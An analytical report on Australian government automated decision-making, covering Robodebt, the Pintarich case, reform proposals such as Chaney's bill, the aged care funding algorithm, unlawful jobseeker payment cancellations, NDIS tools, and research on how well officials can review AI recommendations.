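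*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Federal Court appeal, shows what can happen without such a power. A tax officer entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter to a taxpayer, Pintarich. It said that about $839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later told him he still owed interest. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and express it, and the officer had not reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now make decisions.

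Pintarich lost a concession he had relied on. The same reasoning could prevent someone from appealing against an unfavourable computer-generated letter, because there may be no decision to appeal if no official reached a conclusion. The case also doesn't settle how much thinking an official has to do. The Attorney-General's Department describes systems in which a computer recommends a result and an official signs it with little or no analysis. Such a signature may not always express a conclusion the official has reached.

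Section 6A avoids this problem because it creates a decision in law whether or not anyone thought about the case. DHS could rely on it throughout Robodebt, so a rule requiring express authority to automate would have changed nothing. The section let a computer do only what the secretary could lawfully do, and the secretary could not lawfully raise a debt from an average alone.

Making the secretary legally responsible for the computer's decisions did not help either. The responsible secretary headed the Department of Social Services, which administered the Act, but the Department of Human Services ran the computer. Finn Pratt, who was the Social Services secretary when Cabinet approved the scheme, had not noticed that the proposal no longer mentioned averaging.

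### Fixed rules, judgement and missing facts

A department that wants a new power to automate sends instructions to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills. The office's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments to separate decisions that rest on objective criteria from those that need judgement. For example, whether an applicant is over 18 is objective, but deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person", has made reasonable efforts or should get a licence takes judgement.

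A program applies the same criteria every time, whereas an official exercising discretion must consider the merits of each case. A department that wants to automate judgement should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and Senate committees will ask about it when they examine the bill. Neither step prohibits automating judgement. The 2026 bill to change disability support, as introduced, covered "evaluative determinations", which according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* included exercising a discretion or forming a state of mind.

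The guidance also requires the bill to name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the computer's decisions. This is usually a minister or an agency head, though a body with its own legal personality may be named instead. The guidance has become vaguer about telling people that a decision is automated. In 2025, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) called it good practice for the bill to include an express duty to notify everyone subject to an automated decision. The March 2026 version drops that advice. It says only that transparency requirements and safeguards are expected, and refers departments to the Attorney-General's Department for the current ones.

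Robodebt would easily have passed the test for judgement, because a person's earnings in a given fortnight are a matter of fact and the income test is arithmetic. But DHS often did not know what the person had earned in each fortnight. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a program that reads an applicant's identity documents and approves a payment if they are over 18. Robodebt worked more like a program that estimated the age of anyone who failed to send a document. Departments should therefore also have to state whether they hold evidence of every fact the rule needs, and what the program will do when they don't.

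The guidance and the Senate's scrutiny both apply only when a department wants new legislation. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that a parliamentary committee obtained detailed answers about a biosecurity tool that decides whether arriving vessels must file extra paperwork. The committee added that the government should have offered this information without being asked. No committee could have questioned Robodebt this way in 2015, because officials had told Cabinet that the scheme needed no legislation.

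### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Holmes made two recommendations about automation in general.

- **17.1:** The Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. Wherever the government automates decisions, the people affected should have "a clear path" to seek review. Departmental websites should tell people about the automation and explain "in plain language how the process works". Agencies should make business rules and algorithms available "to enable independent expert scrutiny".
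- **17.2:** The Commonwealth "should consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing body", that can keep watch on automated decisions and audit how agencies make them. The body would look at the technical aspects of these processes and at their impact on fairness, "the avoiding of bias, and client usability".

A path to review would have changed nothing, since recipients already had one and hardly any of them completed it. A plain explanation on the DHS website would have helped more. A recipient who read that DHS would spread their annual wages evenly across the year could have seen why the debt was wrong and might have known which payslips to look for.

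Publishing the business rules before July 2015 would probably have revealed the illegality about a year and a half sooner. Once outsiders understood the method in early 2017, Carney and the barrister Peter Hanks both found the legal flaw within months. But DHS kept averaging incomes for more than two more years, so exposure alone might not have stopped it.

The list of things the audit body in recommendation 17.2 would examine surprisingly omits whether the system is lawful. An auditor could perhaps treat an unlawful debt as unfair. But one who examined only software, bias and usability could have suggested a better website and left income averaging in place, much as the Ombudsman did in 2017. An auditor who compared a sample of debts with employers' payslips would have quickly exposed the scheme, but Holmes did not propose giving the auditor power to halt it.

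### What the government has done since 2023

Both recommendations ask the government only to "consider" something, and in its 2023 response the government agreed to do so. The independent MP Chaney told Parliament in 2026 that the government had accepted the recommendations and then failed to implement them, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported. She is right that there is still no framework, but Holmes's wording means ministers could claim to have carried out both recommendations without passing a law.

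The government's main step was a public consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated decision-making reform* summarises 41 submissions, eight roundtables, three further discussions and a survey of 20 people. Between 75 and 90 per cent of survey respondents gave the top rating to each of seven measures, including human correction of errors, a right to review and an explanation of the decision. None wanted looser rules for computers than for officials. The survey is too small to represent the public, but the submissions and roundtables had similar themes. People wanted agencies to assess risks before starting a system and to monitor it afterwards, with exemptions only in exceptional circumstances such as national security.

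The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), made one of the more useful suggestions, which was that agencies might have to record what information goes into an automated system and where it came from. Under such a rule, DHS would have had to record that its earnings figures were employers' totals for periods of up to a year. Anyone comparing that record with a fortnightly income test could have seen the mismatch.

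*Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the government included a framework for automated decisions in its list of AI priorities in July 2026. The Attorney-General will lead the work, which aims to make decisions fair, accurate and transparent (techpartner.news, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). This was less of an advance than it sounds, because the Attorney-General's Department was already leading the development of a framework in November 2024.

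Parliament has legislated on one narrower point. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* confirms the date. HWL Ebsworth's *Privacy reforms* gives three conditions from the 2024 bill. A computer program must make the decision or substantially and directly help staff make it, the program must use the affected person's own information, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect their rights or interests. The duty applies to government agencies, and it covers ordinary software as well as AI.

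Robodebt would have met all three conditions, including in the versions where an officer applied the average. But the duty would probably have changed nothing, because DHS could have complied with a sentence in its privacy policy saying that it used tax and benefit records to decide whether people had debts. It would not have had to mention averaging or tell any recipient that a computer had calculated their debt.

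It may still improve on current practice. According to a news report republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026), at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making, but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites. A stronger proposal would let people request meaningful information about how an agency had made a substantially automated decision about them. The government has agreed to introduce this right as part of its broader privacy reforms. If DHS had been required to answer such requests truthfully, recipients' lawyers would have learned about averaging early.

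In recommendation 20.5, Holmes also called for the government to bring back the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that advised on administrative law until the government closed it in 2015, the year Robodebt began. In recommendation 23.4, she asked for the restored Council to train public servants in administrative law and prepare resources for them. Parliament re-established the Council in 2024, in the Act that created the Administrative Review Tribunal. The Council can inquire into problems across government and report on them, but it can't order an agency to stop.

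The old Council's 2004 report on automation warned, among other things, that officials could lose their skills and come to rely on the computer by default. DHS still designed Robodebt a decade later, so more guidance would probably not have helped much. But an active Council might have helped in 2017, because it could have taken up Carney's decision or Hanks's lecture and reported the legal problem to a minister outside DHS and DSS.

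Agencies also have a Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, last updated in December 2025. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) pointed out that the policy is mandatory for agencies but covers only AI, whereas most automated decisions come from conventional software. The table shows the status of each rule in early December 2026 and whether it would apply to a system like Robodebt.

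| Rule | Status | Would it apply to Robodebt? |
|---|---|---|
| Powers to automate, such as section 6A | Law | Yes |
| General administrative law, including the requirement that decisions be lawful | Law | Yes |
| Privacy policy duty | Law, starting on 10 December 2026 | Yes |
| Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government | Mandatory policy, not legislation | No, because the scheme did not use AI |
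| Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions | Voluntary guidance | Yes |
| Parliamentary Counsel's drafting note | Guidance, expressly not official policy | Only if the department sought new legislation |
| Right to request an explanation | Agreed by the government, not legislated | Yes |
| Attorney-General's framework | In development | Depends on its final terms |
| Chaney's bill | Introduced, not passed | Yes |

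### What the Chaney bill would require

Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026, after complaints about automated funding decisions in aged care. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a single standard for the whole of government. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, lists no votes on the bill, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

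According to OPAX's machine-written summary, the bill would regulate automation that other Acts authorise and would not create a new power to automate. Chaney's March policy paper describes what she wanted in more detail, but the bill may not include all of the paper's proposals.

The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with exceptions, stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements. Neither rule would have made much difference to Robodebt, because averaging was already unlawful and DHS would have argued that the calculation involved no discretion.

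Agencies would have to keep a person accountable for automated decisions and ensure officials can override high-risk systems. In the paper, Chaney went further, proposing that a person also be required to check high-risk decisions. She counted a use as high-risk if, for example, it significantly affects someone's rights or has minimal human oversight. The online version of Robodebt would have met both criteria.

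Letting officers override the computer would have helped some of the people who telephoned, because an officer could have accepted a payslip the computer had not used, but it would not have helped people who never replied. Even compulsory checking would not have stopped the scheme, because DHS could have told the checkers to accept the averaged income, as it told its compliance officers in 2015 and again from 2017.

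Agencies would also have to assess risks before automating. DHS told Cabinet that its way of assessing income had not changed, so it could easily have written a reassuring risk assessment too. Chaney's paper proposes a better safeguard, that agencies should publish the results of tests they run before a system starts. DHS knew from its 2014 comparison that averaged debts almost never matched manual ones. If the law had made DHS publish that result before seeking Cabinet's approval, Robodebt might well never have started. Of all the proposals in the paper and the bill, this one would have had the best chance of stopping it, provided that DHS couldn't choose which tests to disclose.

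The paper proposes a quick internal review and then an external one for high-risk decisions, in which the tribunal can make the decision itself instead of sending the case back through the same program. That matters for some newer systems, although Robodebt recipients already had this right at the AAT.

Finally, the bill would create a public register of automated systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit them. Journalists and lawyers could have learned from a register entry that Robodebt existed. An audit could have exposed it sooner, if the auditors had tested whether people owed the money. But Chaney's paper proposes powers for the Ombudsman to assess how agencies use automation, which fall short of a power to suspend a system.

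### Why individual rights are not enough

Carney has argued that individual rights do not remove the systemic causes of failures like Robodebt. A right to an explanation or a review helps a person who understands the debt letter, has the energy to dispute it and can find the documents. If that person wins, the agency can correct that one debt and still apply the same rule to the next recipient, as DHS did after it lost cases at the tribunal.

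The government has accepted part of this. In its consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department acknowledged that considerable harm can occur before a complaint leads a tribunal or court to stop it. The department drew on work by the legal academics Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray, who want safeguards at every stage, from design to the period after a decision. Most of the safeguards that apply before a system starts, or to the system as a whole, don't depend on anyone complaining.

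Individual rights are still useful beyond the individual case. Amato could sue only because she had a right to challenge her own debt, and her lawsuit led the government to concede publicly that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Removing review rights because few people use them would also remove one of the few ways to discover a bad rule. It is therefore worrying that, according to UTS (2026), the disability support bill as introduced removed the usual internal review for automated decisions.

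### How flexible the rules should be

Applying a strict law to every automated process would be wasteful. Agencies use software to process Medicare rebates and register business names, and an elaborate assessment of each small change would delay services without protecting anyone. The Attorney-General's Department similarly says that extending the framework to all administrative actions could impose costs with no clear benefit to individuals. The technology changes quickly, so a statute written around today's software could soon be out of date. Publishing the details of a fraud-detection system could also help people evade it.

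Detailed rules can turn into a checklist. In 2015, officials got Robodebt through such a checklist by answering that legislation was "not required". A broad duty to have evidence for every decision would be harder to satisfy by filling in a form.

But flexibility is risky if an agency can decide how much of the law applies to it. DHS would surely have classified Robodebt as low-risk, because it regarded the scheme as a faster version of its long-standing data-matching. Parliament should set the risk categories according to how a decision can affect a person. The strictest rules would apply to any system that can create a debt or reduce a benefit, however simple its software. Agencies could then choose their own methods of testing and supervision.

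The law also needs a consequence that takes effect without an investigation. Under *Pintarich*, a computer's output may have no legal force unless a statute gives it some. Parliament could therefore allow a program to make a decision against someone only if the agency had published the program's rule and test results, obtained independent legal advice that the rule was lawful, and held evidence of every fact the decision required. If the agency missed a condition, the output would not count as a decision, and the agency could not rely on it to collect money. The same conditions would have to apply to officials who adopt the program's figures, or an agency could avoid them by having staff approve the output.

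An agency could ignore these conditions too, as DHS ignored the Act. But a recipient's lawyer could check online whether the agency had published its rule and test results, without needing internal emails or a royal commission. The penalty should apply only to decisions that harm the person. Otherwise people could lose payments that a non-compliant program had correctly granted and, like Pintarich, bear the cost of the agency's mistake.

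## Comparing later systems in aged care, disability support and unemployment payments

The government has not finished its framework, but agencies have kept automating decisions. In aged care, a computer sets how much funding older people get for care at home. In unemployment payments, a computer cancelled the benefits of people who had missed compulsory tasks. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, plans to use computer tools to help decide who qualifies and how much they get. To compare these programmes with Robodebt, we need to know what the computer decides, which law allows it, whether staff can change the result, how faults were discovered and who could stop it.

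### How the aged care tool sets funding

Support at Home, the federal home-care programme for older people, began in November 2025. An assessor records a person's needs in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then assigns the person a funding level, according to the national auditor (ANAO) in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), which summarises the Ombudsman's investigation.

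The questionnaire combines 11 validated assessment instruments. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. Experts can disagree, and each instrument has its own error rate, so the errors build up. If each instrument were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only about 57 per cent of people. This hypothetical example exaggerates the effect on funding, because a small error in one instrument often won't move a person to a different level. But nobody has studied how well the combined result predicts the services people go on to need.

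The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the process, and the department told HelloCare (2025) that the tool follows those rules and is not artificial intelligence. The department is probably right, but Robodebt was not artificial intelligence either.

### How assessors lost the power to override

In May 2025, the official guide let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, and the software had buttons for doing so. The Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email headed "Dot points on override", which officials circulated on 14 October and marked as high importance. When the programme started in November, assessors could no longer adjust the result. According to HelloCare (2026), the department removed this power without a public announcement or consultation. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool,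 said the group had meant it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

Assessors can therefore gather evidence but can't change the outcome, and human review requires both. They still control the answers that go into the tool, so an assessor who thinks a result is badly wrong might be tempted to adjust them until the funding looks right. Letting assessors openly override the tool with written reasons would be safer, because the department could see how often they disagreed with it and why.

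### Whether the results are wrong

The Medical Republic reported that Kate Chaney told Parliament older people were losing support even as their condition declined. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026 after complaints about automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

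The complaints do not show how often the tool is wrong. In the report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate an error rate.

The department's evidence doesn't settle the question either. It cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reported that a Senate hearing established that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. These accounts are compatible if the department tested the questions but not the final rule for turning answers into funding.

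A fair test would give independent assessors a random sample of cases without showing them the tool's results, then compare their funding levels with the tool's. DHS made a similar comparison before Robodebt and went ahead despite the result.

On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but, according to EconoTimes, could not yet tell whether independent specialists could use it to recalculate a person's result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with Holmes's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The finding on 17.2 seems a little harsh, since one department can hardly set up an auditor for the whole government.

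### The case for the tool, and who can change it

The government argues that aged care funding is limited and that a standard tool shares it out consistently and equitably. Inconsistency is a real problem, because two assessors can judge the same person differently, and a generous one may use up money that somebody else needs more. Speed matters too. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting an average of 53.5 days for an assessment in October 2025.

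The speed argument supports using a computer, but it does not justify forbidding people to correct its results, because an override takes extra time only when somebody makes one. The consistency argument is stronger, though the department could address much of that concern by requiring assessors to give reasons for overrides and comparing how often different assessors override the tool.

The Ombudsman recommended a law letting decision-makers replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

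Members of Parliament noticed the problem fairly quickly. In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override.

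*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November for immediate legislation to the same effect. In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. A year after the programme began, assessors still couldn't override the algorithm's results.

### How a jobseeker's payment could be cancelled

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on unemployment payments who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Contracted employment providers record most of the missed tasks, and Services Australia applies the financial penalties.

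After five demerits and two checks on whether they can meet their requirements, a person enters a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, waits four weeks and has to reapply.

Until April 2022, the law required the secretary to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

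DEWR and Services Australia changed neither their procedures nor the computer system. An official still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer immediately cancelled the payment without anyone considering whether it should be cancelled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these cancellations were unlawful. Section 6A allowed a computer to make the secretary's decisions but did not remove the new duty to consider the person's circumstances.

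This system would have passed a simple check for human involvement, because an official examined each of these cases. The official could accept a person's excuse, but if they rejected it, they could not spare the person the penalty.

### Why two agencies missed one word

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had not planned any changes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment, and they never considered its effect on automated cancellations.

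Services Australia noticed the missing "must". In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail and described a meeting as "critically important". The agencies met four days later, and DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes. Services Australia had no record of how it satisfied itself that this was right. In 2015 the policy department had raised the legal objection and the agency paying benefits had reassured it. This time the roles were reversed, but one agency again accepted the other's assurance in place of a legal answer.

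Quality checks missed the error too. The Ombudsman advises agencies to test an automated system against the legislation each time they modify it. DEWR's case reviews covered matters such as demerits and capability assessments. A case could pass such a review even if the final step was unlawful, much as a Robodebt debt could match DHS's specification and still be unlawful.

Parliament had tried to prevent this sort of problem with the 2022 amendments, which required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. After Holmes's report, the secretary deferred it to keep it consistent with the government-wide framework the report recommended. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, there was still no Digital Protections Framework. The Ombudsman pointed out that the secretary could have made one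 and revised it later.

### The people affected and what they got back

DEWR's secretary paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, after what the Ombudsman considered a significant delay. The secretary told the Ombudsman about the pause in December 2024 and the public in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still warning people that they could lose their payments under the paused rule.

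The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them, compared with about 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

DEWR offered compensation only to people it thought would have kept their payment if officials had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, about two-thirds, which implies it thought most of them should not have been penalised. Services Australia had paid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of the basic payment.

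People who wanted more had to make another claim and find evidence of losses from up to three years earlier. The Ombudsman thought this was unfair, because the agencies had made the mistake. The first letters did not give the date of the cancellation. As under Robodebt, recipients had to supply old records to correct the government's mistake.

Missing information also affected who was penalised. Providers passed on little about people's circumstances, so the outcome depended heavily on what people were willing to tell an official they had never met. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of findings that a person could not meet their requirements were based on newly disclosed information.

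Faults in the system affected more than these 964 people. An earlier error had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. After the July pause, the computer also cancelled 45 people's payments under a different provision, section 42AM, which DEWR did not pause until September.

The Ombudsman cited a Guardian headline about more than 300,000 illegal cancellations when noting concerns about section 42AM, but did not endorse the number. Deloitte reviewed the system for DEWR and found in June 2025 that the software had become unstable and did not match the law's intent. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

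### Why the penalties came back

DEWR argues that the framework reserves financial penalties for people who persistently miss their obligations without a good reason, while protecting the most vulnerable. Nearly 700,000 people were in the employment service in May 2025, so some automation is probably unavoidable. A computer can consistently record appointments and send reminders without having the power to cancel anyone's payment.

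In its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the first report. In December 2025 the government committed $44 million, largely for "human decision-makers" who would consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

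Centrelink payment cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026 (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). DEWR pointed to IT changes and better guidance and training (Brookes, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, 2026). Welfare groups on DEWR's reference group objected that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The Antipoverty Centre put the number of cancellations in a single year before the pause at more than 80,000 (*Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, 2026).

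Advocates also say that the computer can still cancel a payment without human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with what the government said it was funding. DEWR could help resolve this by publishing how often officials find no reasonable excuse but decide not to cancel. Its compensation review suggests that this should happen often, so if it almost never does, officials probably aren't using their discretion.

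### What the disability support law permits

According to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), Parliament passed the NDIS amendments on 19 August 2026, and they received royal assent the next day. The bill as introduced let computers make decisions, even ones that involve judgement, without the usual internal review.

Weisenberger, a critic, writes that the legislation hands decisions to a computer program, removes the right of appeal and takes 240,000 disabled people out of the scheme. These claims need to be assessed separately. A power to automate does not oblige the agency to automate every decision. Internal review is different from an appeal to a tribunal, so removing one does not in itself remove the other. The 240,000 figure concerns eligibility, which Parliament could have narrowed without automation.

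There are still good reasons for concern. Chaney told Parliament that the government was introducing automated tools to determine eligibility and then the level of support. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a move towards computer-guided planning, in which software generates a budget after an assessment of the person's needs. Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the planned assessment tool, I-CAN, had not been validated or approved by the medical devices regulator.

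Supporters expect these tools to produce more consistent, efficient and fair decisions than people make unaided. Chaney herself accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and leave staff more time for complex cases. But decisions about disability budgets often aren't routine. Consistency is also a weaker test than accuracy, because a tool could consistently give everyone 20 per cent too little.

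The agency can still test the tool before relying on it. Two assessors should separately assess the same people to check whether the resulting budgets match, and experienced planners should then judge whether the budgets would cover the support each person needs. The rules in force on the first day should also set out who can change a budget. In aged care, the guidance issued six months before the launch was a poor indication of what assessors could do.

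### How the three systems compare with Robodebt

| Check | Robodebt | Aged care tool | Jobseeker penalties | NDIS tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Act did not allow debts based on averaging alone | Aged Care Rules 2025 | The Act required a discretion that nobody used | 2026 amendments; the bill included powers to automate |
| Testing | DHS ignored a poor result | Trials used earlier versions | Reviews missed the change in the law | Not yet validated, according to critics |
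| Staff | Often powerless, or following an unlawful rule | Can enter answers but not override the result | Could accept an excuse but not waive the penalty | Depends on the operating rules |
| Review | DHS lost cases but kept the rule | Exceptional-circumstances route due in January 2027 | Available, but poorly explained | Bill removed internal review of automated decisions |
| Ombudsman | Published a reassuring report | Found unreasonable administration | Found unlawful cancellations | No findings yet |
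| Who stopped it | The minister, after more than four years | Nobody | DEWR's secretary, until October 2026 | Planned, so the agency can still delay it |

The Ombudsman's work has improved the most since 2017, when the office left its staff's legal analysis out of its report. In 2025 it published its conclusion that the agencies had acted contrary to law. But the aged care department could still note the Ombudsman's main recommendation without accepting it.

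The jobseeker cancellations differ from Robodebt in how they became unlawful. DHS adopted a new method that the existing law did not allow, whereas DEWR kept an old method after Parliament had changed the law. The Ombudsman did not find that DEWR officials had hidden legal warnings given before the change, and DEWR's secretary eventually reported the problem. The failure looks more like carelessness than concealment, but the people affected still lost four weeks' income.

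Aged care resembles Robodebt less closely. Its assessment tool is not used to recover past benefits, and an assessor collects information about each person before the tool produces a result. No document can show the right answer as a payslip could, because people can reasonably disagree about how much help someone needs.

The most important difference from Robodebt is that the ban on overrides in aged care appears to be lawful. Robodebt ended because averaging could not be defended in court. A court reviewing an aged care decision might correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but it would probably then have to apply the same formula. If the formula gives people too little care, the government or Parliament will have to change it.

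## Choosing what reviewers do when an AI system recommends the decision

Robodebt, the aged care tool and the jobseeker penalties all ran on fixed rules, so the same facts always gave the same result. Agencies can now also use large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. A language model could read a person's whole file, recommend a decision on whether they owe money and write out its reasons. The usual safeguard is to have an official check each recommendation. Researchers have tested fairly directly how well people can check recommendations like these, and the results depend a lot on what the official has to check and how.

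### What changes when there is no fixed rule to read

Robodebt's main error was in the rule it was designed to apply, so anyone who understood why one averaged debt was invalid could see what was wrong with the other averaged debts. A language model has no such rule for a lawyer to read. It might read one payslip correctly and then enter the wrong pay period from the next, and a reviewer who catches that mistake learns little about the other files.

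A language model can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Polish examiners who marked AI answers to a legal qualifying exam worried that such "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but people probably find it harder to stay alert for rare errors.

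Some systems carry out decisions as well as recommending them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, define an AI agent as one that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each action. An agent could match the records, write to the recipient, interpret the reply and start recovering the money. If it misread the first record, every later document might appear to confirm the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised an agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed faults that produced no warning, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

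| Lesson from Robodebt | Does it carry over to language models and agents? |
|---|---|
| Settle the legal premise before starting | Yes. A mistaken premise in the system's instructions can affect every case |
| A person's silence does not prove a debt | Yes, however well the system explains its conclusion |
| Reviewers must be able to get evidence and change the result | Yes, and they also need to check the system's account of the evidence |
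| Reading the rule reveals the error | Only partly. The agency also has to test the system on cases with known answers |
| One bad decision exposes the whole method | Only if the error comes from something the cases share |

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Governments relied on human oversight before language models became common. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidance. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a computer, as the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen emphasised that a person must keep discretion over the decision. The other seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

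Green first objects that people often can't do the job these policies give them. One reason is automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. People also reject good advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

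Explanations don't reliably help reviewers, because they can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green attributes much of the difficulty to agencies adopting an algorithm because they expect it to outperform their staff, then asking the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Green's second objection is that a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. Reviewers can also be blamed for the system's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although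 he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Robodebt supports the second objection more clearly than the first, because the manual step that DHS added in 2017 made the scheme look safer while officers still followed instructions to average. Obeying a rule and trusting a computer can overlap, though. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers, and suggests that they may over-rely on it because they think it simply "implements the law". A DHS officer who believed that averaging simply implemented the law would have had no reason to look at the Act.

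Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. If an algorithm is safe only when staff override it often, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

This is a good rule, but his pessimism about reviewers may not apply equally to every decision. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer can't verify a prediction from the file and can only weigh it against their own guess, but they can use a payslip to check what someone earned in a fortnight. Study results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that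 did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, also reports mixed results. In one trial, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges without the tool. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

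### When reviewers accepted bad advice

The experiment most like work in a benefits office took place in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. These caseworkers help people apply but don't decide their claims. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, so some caseworkers had a chatbot that was right 53 per cent of the time and others had one that was always right.

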